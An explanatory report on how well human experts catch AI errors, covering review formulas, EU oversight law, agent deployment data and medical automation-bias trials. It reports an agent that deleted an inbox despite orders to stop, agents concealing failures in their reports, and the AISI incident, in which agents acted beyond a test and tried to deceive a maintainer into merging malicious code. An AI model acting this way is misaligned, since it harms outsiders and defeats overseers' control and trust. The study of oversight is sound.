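# Relying on human experts to catch AI errors

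## What does it mean to rely on experts to catch AI errors?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors what the system produces or does and intervenes when something is wrong. When judging the work takes training, that person has to be an expert reviewer, whom others expect to accept, correct or stop it. Hospitals, law firms and software companies all rely on such reviewers.

A radiologist might open a chest X-ray and find that software has already read the image and drafted a report describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. The radiologist looks at the image, reads the draft, changes a phrase and signs, and the doctor on the ward treats the patient accordingly. Such tools are on their way into hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration has given one of them, Aidoc's First Read, its Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but is not approval,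 according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Aidoc has since released a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). First Read is still investigational.

Suppose an AI-drafted radiology report misses a small tumour. The radiologist's signature protects the patient only if the error is visible in the material available to the radiologist. The radiologist must also examine that material, judge it better than the software did, and be able to act before the patient is harmed.

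The error in this example is easy to see because the tumour is on the image. Errors are often harder to see. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal practice, distinguishes errors of commission, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A lawyer can check a citation against a database, but nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent. The lawyer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save. A radiologist who reads the draft closely but the image hastily has the same problem, because nothing in the draft points to what it left out.

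People can check an AI's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and the web). They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Expertise in the subject may also not be enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight usually goes either to subject experts or to people trained in how AI fails. A radiologist who can spot a tumour may not know which kinds of image the software gets wrong.

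Acting in time is easy for a reviewer who only has to retype a sentence, but in other settings it may be impossible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of arrangements that give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. All four conditions must hold for the reviewer to stop an error, so if each held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the reviewer would stop only about two errors in three.

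### Supervised use, autonomous deployment and overreach

In supervised use, a qualified person can correct or stop the system before it does serious harm. In autonomous deployment, outputs or actions take effect without a person checking them first or standing ready to intervene. The radiologist's hospital practises supervised use, but if the same software sent its reports straight to the ward, that would be autonomous deployment. An arrangement can therefore drift from supervised to autonomous without anybody deciding it should, for example when the caseload doubles and the radiologist signs each report in four seconds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a human in the loop "is not a binary safeguard". It proposes measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the system recovers, none of which can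 be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

Some errors are plain mistakes, such as a wrong measurement. Overreach is more troublesome and takes two forms. An AI system may claim more than its work supports, as when it rules out a fracture from an image too blurred to tell, or reports that a program works after testing half of it. It may also act beyond what anyone authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses the word in the second sense. Participants in the study supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, including two that read financial data or personal messages. The paper opens with a real incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she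 told it to stop.

A reviewer finds unsupported claims by comparing them with the evidence, and unauthorised actions by comparing the agent's conduct with its instructions. The finished product may not reveal an unauthorised action, since an agent can write a flawless report and delete a folder along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that someone has to assess what an agent does while it is running. They add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures, so an unsupported claim can hide other errors.

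### Before, during or after

A reviewer can approve an action before it takes effect, watch while it happens, or audit it afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms, which are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop". The last term matches auditing only roughly, because a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, whereas an auditor may also reopen single cases.

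The radiologist approves beforehand. For agents, this is done through a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a single action before the agent carries it out. The reviewer can prevent even the first harm and doesn't have to rush, but every action has to wait for a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It also relays warnings from two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, that users who get used to the prompts start approving actions without scrutiny.

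Someone who watches an AI work doesn't delay it, but has to notice trouble as it unfolds and needs a working control to stop it. Products can combine watching with approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes both in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts on websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences before it takes them, and its "watch mode" requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The researcher with the vanishing inbox was watching and noticed the problem, but the stop control failed.

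An auditor has time to compare many cases, which may expose a pattern that no single case would show. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a designer who monitors a system across many tasks for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and eventually retrains it. But the audit comes too late for the case that went wrong, unless somebody can reverse the damage. Auditing alone therefore amounts to supervised use only where the auditor can catch an error before it does serious harm. That would be true of a mistaken invoice that the customer has thirty days to pay, but not of a mistaken drug dose. With agents, the auditor also needs a record of actions, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, because a record of predictions leaves out most of what an agent does.

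### Other reasons to keep a person involved

Catching errors is one of several reasons to involve a person in an automated decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how the law treats such involvement, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine purposes a regulator might have for it, including correcting errors, giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, allocating liability, slowing things down and preserving jobs. They object that policymakers rarely say which of these they have in mind, and that without knowing this, nobody can tell whether the person is improving anything.

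Some decisions depend on values. Even if software correctly estimates that an operation has a one-in-ten chance of killing a frail patient, somebody still has to decide whether to operate. Crootof and colleagues describe a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions are available, applied to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who steps in is both correcting a prediction and respecting the patient's conviction.

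Relying on an expert also makes someone accountable for the result. A radiologist who signs off on a result is accountable for a mistake in it whether or not a radiologist could have caught it. The same study recounts the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship's navigation system showed which station had control of the steering, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station was steering. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, but holding someone responsible did not make the display easier to read. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

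A person may be indispensable for judging values or being accountable for a decision and still be bad at detecting errors. Those roles may be good reasons to involve people, but they aren't evidence of how many errors get through.

### What review removes and what it adds

Whether a reviewer makes the output more accurate depends on three numbers. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer detects. A wrong override is a reviewer's rejection or alteration of an output that was correct, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that suffer one. Errors that slip past the reviewer make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs, and errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Added together, they give the remaining error rate:

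remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds, which is to say only if *e*·*d* exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f*. The formula generously supposes that a reviewer who detects an error also puts it right. Here it is at work on 10,000 outputs from each of two imaginary systems:

| | Error-prone system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
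| Error rate *e* | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate *d* | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong-override rate *f* | 2% | 2% |
| Errors before review | 500 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer removes | 400 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 190 | 199 |
| Errors after review | 290 | 229 |

Review is well worth having for the error-prone system, but it leaves the accurate one with more than four times as many errors as it started with. This is mostly because the accurate system gives the reviewer so many correct outputs to wrongly override. Even a reviewer who caught all 50 errors would add 199 new ones. At a catch rate of 40%, review would reduce errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrode fewer than about one in 500 correct outputs.

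The drop in the catch rate from 80% to 40% is hypothetical, but there is reason to expect a similar drop. As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. For this reason, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can become more expensive. The paper also warns that if AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

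A system can be so bad that almost any review helps. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its accusations were wrong when it worked alone, and 44% were wrong when a person had reviewed the case, which is still a terrible error rate for a process that includes human review. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is at best a rough guide to how much the reviewers helped.

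Some errors usually do more harm than others, but the analysis above counts them all equally. A missed tumour, for example, is worse than an unnecessary second scan. If an error that the reviewer could have removed does *k* times the harm of a wrong override, review reduces total harm when *k*·*e*·*d* exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f*. In the accurate system, that happens once *k* passes about ten. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar calculation for AI systems that check other work. Showing these AI overseers a detailed record of how each item was produced cut their misses from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarms from 39% to 60%. If flawed and correct items are equally common, the detailed record reduces total harm only when a missed error does more than about fifteen times the harm of a false alarm.

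Applying this calculation to a real system requires measuring *d* and *f*, which can't be inferred from a reviewer's seniority or apparent diligence. Both measurements need items whose correct answers are already known. Planting known errors among real outputs gives the catch rate, and including outputs already confirmed as correct gives the rate of wrong overrides. *EduPanel* (2026), which had experts check an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, comes close to measuring both. The experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs. If every flag had led to a correction or a wrong override, review at those rates would have reduced the total number of errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18% of the time. In fact, the experts often flagged a problem but left their own rating unchanged. Adding a second reviewer raises the catch rate only if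 that reviewer catches errors the first one misses, and it may also raise the rate of wrong overrides.

Often a reviewer sees only some of the outputs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives a companion formula for the rest. If a share *b* of outputs goes to review, and that share contains a fraction *R* of all the errors, the error rate among the unreviewed outputs is *e*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*). Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer sees a fifth of its outputs. If that fifth contains 60% of the errors, the error rate among the unreviewed outputs falls to 2.5%, whereas random selection would leave it at 5%. The errors that reach the reviewer are still subject to *d* and *f*.

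### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about relying on people to catch a machine's errors is much older than present AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Engineers install an automatic control system because it can do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. Research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the computer was installed because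 human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the human should overrule it. Bainbridge called this monitoring role "an impossible task", and added that operators lose the skills they need for taking over when they don't use them.

The half-hour limit does not apply directly to radiologists, because each case gives them a new image and a decision to make, unlike watching a dial. But the difficulty of overruling a better judge applies to them almost unchanged. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes this difficulty in medical diagnosis, where software meant to overcome people's imperfections ends up being overseen by those same people, though the paper also cites cases in which operators did identify a machine's errors. Bainbridge did not propose doing without operators. On this view, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need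 a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

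## How much of present AI safety depends on people catching errors?

Much of present AI safety depends on people catching errors, but the amount varies by area. One way to judge it is to imagine removing the reviewer. Review is the main barrier if most harmful errors would then get through, one of several if tests, access limits or other safeguards would still stop many of them, and nominal if little would change. By that standard, a clinician's review is often the main barrier when no regulator has examined the AI being used. Companies that run agents usually combine review with technical limits, while programmers' approval of an agent's individual actions has in many cases become nominal. European law includes a duty of human oversight that doesn't apply yet.

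### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and border control as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that will use it, or both. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own knowledge or other evidence.

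Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would accept one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in twenty-five. Independence is doubtful, though, when both look at the same blurred image. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can lead to someone being detained.

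Article 14's requirements concern what overseers are able to do, and they set no minimum catch rate. A hospital could give a radiologist training, a clear display and full authority to override the software, and the radiologist might still miss half its errors. Overseers who are aware of automation bias can also still be affected by it.

The organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers and, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, must pick people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that nobody says who these overseers are or how the rule will be enforced. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the EU AI Act obliges member states to set penalties for infringements. But an inspector would still have to decide what counts as "necessary competence", and the technical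 standards that might have helped are late.

Those late standards are one reason the duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also cites delays in setting up the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems put on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could run for years without the oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities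 must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Nobody can enforce Article 14 yet, and even when it applies, human oversight will be one of several safeguards. Oversight is meant in particular to address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy.

### Clinicians as the final check

Medicine already relies on human review. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before putting them into effect.

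How much safety depends on the clinician's approval varies with the checks that came before it. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, so a tool normally has to satisfy them before it reaches the radiologist, who is then one of several safeguards. But Toro-Tobon points out that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that family doctors use general-purpose generative AI, in both cases often without any regulation. Unless the hospital has run its own tests, the clinician may be the first person outside the development team to judge whether such a system is right, and would then be the main safeguard against its errors.

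Overruling an AI tool can be uncomfortable for an expert. Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may undergo needless and possibly harmful care. If the specialist overrides it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the specialist is liable. The specialist therefore has a personal reason to accept the flag even when it is probably wrong, so even skilled and attentive specialists would catch fewer false alarms.

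Toro-Tobon concludes that the regulators' assumption is fragile, because clinicians who are already short of time must correct complex software as well as look after patients. Toro-Tobon also argues that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The thyroid case is hypothetical, and arguments about workload and liability can't establish how many errors clinicians miss. The article does show that three major health authorities have based their advice on clinicians catching those errors.

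### Agents inside companies

No comparable authority tells companies how to supervise agents, so the evidence has to come from what companies do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Among these systems, 74% relied on people to check outputs for correctness, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many teams combining methods. Of the agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

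The paper's summary says the 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey question doesn't support that word. Only 31 people answered it, and they could choose several methods, so the figure represents about 23 respondents who included human checking among their methods. It also includes checks during development, so it doesn't measure the share of live outputs that somebody reviews. The step counts come from 60 respondents. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and conference audiences, and they warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

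The interviews show why teams want people involved. Three-quarters of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning no set of test tasks with known answers, and many had no quick way of checking whether an output was right. Code can be compiled and tested, but when an agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, the first sign of a mistake may be lost money or a delay in a patient's approval. Teams therefore rely on experts. In one company, an agent diagnoses faults in live software and recommends a fix, which an engineer carries out. Teams that use a language model to judge outputs send experts the ones it rates with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

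These teams also limit the damage an agent can do if nobody notices an error. Some agents can read a live system but not change it. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automatic checks run before any change goes live. Others have only the access rights of the employee they are helping. Human review is therefore the main safeguard against wrong answers in many of these companies, and one of several against harmful actions.

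### A million tool calls

Traffic records are better evidence of what an agent does than its builders' description of how they meant it to work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other firms build products on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

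The 73% figure is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. So at least a quarter of the calls had no person visibly involved, and being "involved in some way" is a much weaker standard than checking the work. However, a customer might review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

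The sample also counts calls rather than tasks. A coding agent that edits files 300 times counts 300 times as much as an agent that sends one payment, and software engineering made up nearly half of the traffic. If irreversible actions were spread evenly across calls, an agent making 100 calls during a task would have a better than even chance of taking at least one. They surely aren't spread evenly, but even if only a tiny share of calls are irreversible, a substantial share of tasks could include one. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

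People were visibly involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests the share fell because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Anthropic could examine that second explanation in Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it can follow whole sessions. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving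 actions beforehand to watching and stepping in, which is plausible. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

However, an interruption is weak evidence that a person caught an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some of the rest the user had enough help to continue alone or had changed the requirements. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are also a safeguard, but they cannot help with a mistake the agent is confident about.

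### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's standard safeguard was the permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts and infers that many users click through by reflex. Anthropic published the figure in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check on several of its plans, so it had a reason to emphasize the weakness of human review.

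They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. Anthropic itself thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and a careful person would approve those. Suppose that 100 prompts in every 10,000 ask for something dangerous, and compare two imaginary users:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions rejected | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 200 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |
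| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

A careless user who rejects 3% of prompts at random can have the same approval rate as someone who catches every danger. The approval rate does limit the share of dangers users could be catching when dangerous prompts are common. Nobody knows how common dangerous prompts are, but if one in ten were dangerous, users who reject only 3% of prompts could be catching at most 30% of the dangers.

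For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Evidently users do push back within the same product, and they may read plans more closely than commands. But a user may also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way, whereas they would seldom find much to dislike about a command that lists the files in a folder. Measuring attention separately from preference requires seeded errors (known mistakes planted among real outputs), which Anthropic used in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

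Users' settings are stronger evidence that review of individual actions has become nominal, because interpreting them doesn't require guessing what users were thinking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approved certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

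Someone who turns off approval prompts may still supervise the work. A programmer can give the agent a disposable copy of a project, run tests and read the changes before they reach customers. Anthropic describes engineers at the robotics company Nuro who leave research agents running overnight and review the finished code in the morning. The ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found in 2025 already look dated by comparison. Reviewing results instead of approving each action is adequate for catching a bug in the code, but it comes too late to stop a message the agent sent overnight.

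### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a security test took harmful actions outside the test, and a person who had no part in it stopped the worst of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had asked the agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven different models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

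The most serious sequence began when a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. The agent tried to deceive a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes such a project accepts, into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public also came across malicious code from the agent, but was suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment designed for such code.

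The unsanctioned activity ran unnoticed from 25 July until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious submission. They declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general monitoring after the fact. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

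The institute judged that some of the attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out of it. But AISI had deliberately given them access to the internet, so the sandbox did not protect the maintainer. For people outside the institute, human review was the main barrier, and AISI had neither appointed nor warned the reviewer. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers in general would catch such attempts, since another maintainer might have been busier that day or more trusting.

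In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a common failure in this incident and recent ones at AI companies: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and reasonable practice, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been in place from the start.

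The conditions were unusual, which affects how far the incident generalises. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities, and the public cannot get the models without those filters. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but in others the agent went beyond those limits even though it had all the instructions it needed. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argued that talk of AI going rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incident.

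AISI also could not be certain that the agent knew its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. This is a problem for anyone who supervises an agent by reading its reasoning, because a reviewer who believed the explanation would have concluded that no real person was at risk.

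AISI no longer gives agents open internet access as standard in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) describes extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring since the incident, based on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. If those measures work, a stranger noticing the problem will be one of several safeguards rather than the main one.

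### Why nobody can give a total

Nobody measures how much of AI safety comes from human reviewers, and even perfect records would not yield a single figure, because a reviewer's contribution depends on the other safeguards in place. If a company's AI agents attempt 100 harmful actions, access limits block 90, and a reviewer catches half of the other ten, then 95 are stopped in total. The limits alone would stop 90, so the reviewer seems to contribute five. Without the limits, the reviewer would stop 50 at the same catch rate.

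The available evidence can't be combined into a total either. Article 14 sets out duties, the health authorities' advice sets out expectations, Pan and colleagues surveyed builders who were willing to talk, and Anthropic can see only the use of its own models. None of this covers a lawyer who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a contract, or a manager who acts on a summary without opening the document. Much everyday AI use is reviewed only by the user, who may lack the skill to judge the answer.

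The successes and failures of review are also hard to count. A radiologist who corrects a draft before signing it may leave no trace of the error, and an error the radiologist misses is counted only if someone finds it later. After the July incident, AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

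## How often do experts catch AI errors when tested?

Everyday records don't show the errors that experts miss, but researchers can count them by planting errors in experiments. In medical experiments, doctors given wrong advice, which they usually believed came from a machine, still reached the right answer between a fifth and two-thirds of the time, depending on the study and on their experience. Paid testers supervising a coding agent stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. But experts have also overruled a faulty machine in real use, and in breast screening, radiologists working with AI have found more cancers than those working without it.

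### Physicians with a misleading chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which NEJM AI later published. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half the physicians could consult the chatbot's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

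Under the marking scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing next steps. Physicians given sound AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). For the choice of top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

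These averages probably understate the effect of one piece of wrong advice, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the comparison covers all six cases, as the registered plan implies, and physicians in the flawed group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, their top-diagnosis accuracy on the three flawed cases would be about 62%, nearly 29 points lower than the other group's. This figure isn't a catch rate, because a physician who never opened the recommendation had no error to catch.

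The 14 points are hard to interpret because no group in the trial worked without ChatGPT. A physician who ignored the chatbot could still score below one who got correct answers from it, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The loss of good advice may be the smaller part. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 raised 50 physicians' scores by only two points, a difference that could easily be chance. But those physicians worked on different cases with a different model.

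Sánchez also points out that every participant in the Pakistani trial had received the AI training, so the trial can't show whether training helps. Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training.

### Would a colleague's bad advice do the same harm?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician may make the same mistakes after reading an incorrect note from a senior colleague. If so, "automation bias" is a misleading name for the problem. The trial's results can't settle this because all the planted errors were attributed to ChatGPT.

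To learn whether physicians follow wrong advice more often when they think it comes from an AI, researchers would have to randomly assign them to three groups. Two groups would receive identical wrong advice, with one told that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. The third would work without advice. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the label, and comparing each with the third would show how much harm the advice did.

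In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared physicians who believed they were getting diagnostic advice from an AI with others who believed it came from an experienced radiologist. They gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, and each physician received wrong advice in two of the eight cases. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy under both labels, and the label made no significant difference. The 138 radiologists in the study rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it anyway.

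Zwaan and colleagues are therefore probably right that much of the harm comes from how people take advice in general. But the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference between labels. It also had no group without advice, and it did not test the long, fluent explanations that chatbots produce. A reviewer who misses a collapsed lung fails the patient whatever the cause, but the cause affects the choice of remedy, because teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI won't stop them from deferring to advice regardless of its source.

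The radiologists made the right diagnosis in about half of the cases with wrong advice: 28% were right in both cases, 44% in one, and 28% in neither. The other participants, specialists in internal and emergency medicine with less expertise in reading chest X-rays, were right in about 38% of these cases. None of the physician characteristics that the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would always follow wrong advice.

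### A heart-sound AI that gets steadily worse

Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, whereas AI software can present its answer before they have looked. Making reviewers reach their own conclusion first might therefore protect them from wrong advice.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 German-speaking participants would detect malfunctions in a diagnostic AI. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. They were told beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had manually edited its answers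 so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change their own.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants were right only when they rejected it. They therefore caught 58% of its errors, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the group that answered on their own first, the accuracy of those first answers held steady throughout, and from the second block onwards it was higher than participants' accuracy with the AI's help.

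Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, physicians who did this got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The standard error of this gap is about seven points, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so committing first may have done no harm. But the physicians who committed first had heard the recording and formed their own view, and they still abandoned many correct answers.

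Review only partly corrected the errors of the bad system. In the first block, where the AI was good, participants had the opposite problem of overriding correct answers. The AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, but participants using it were right only 81% of the time. By the formula for the remaining error rate, they must have wrongly overridden between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its single mistake.

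Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI's performance had declined, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked explicitly whether the system had changed. A reviewer who corrects some errors without realising that errors have become common won't report the fault or stop using the system.

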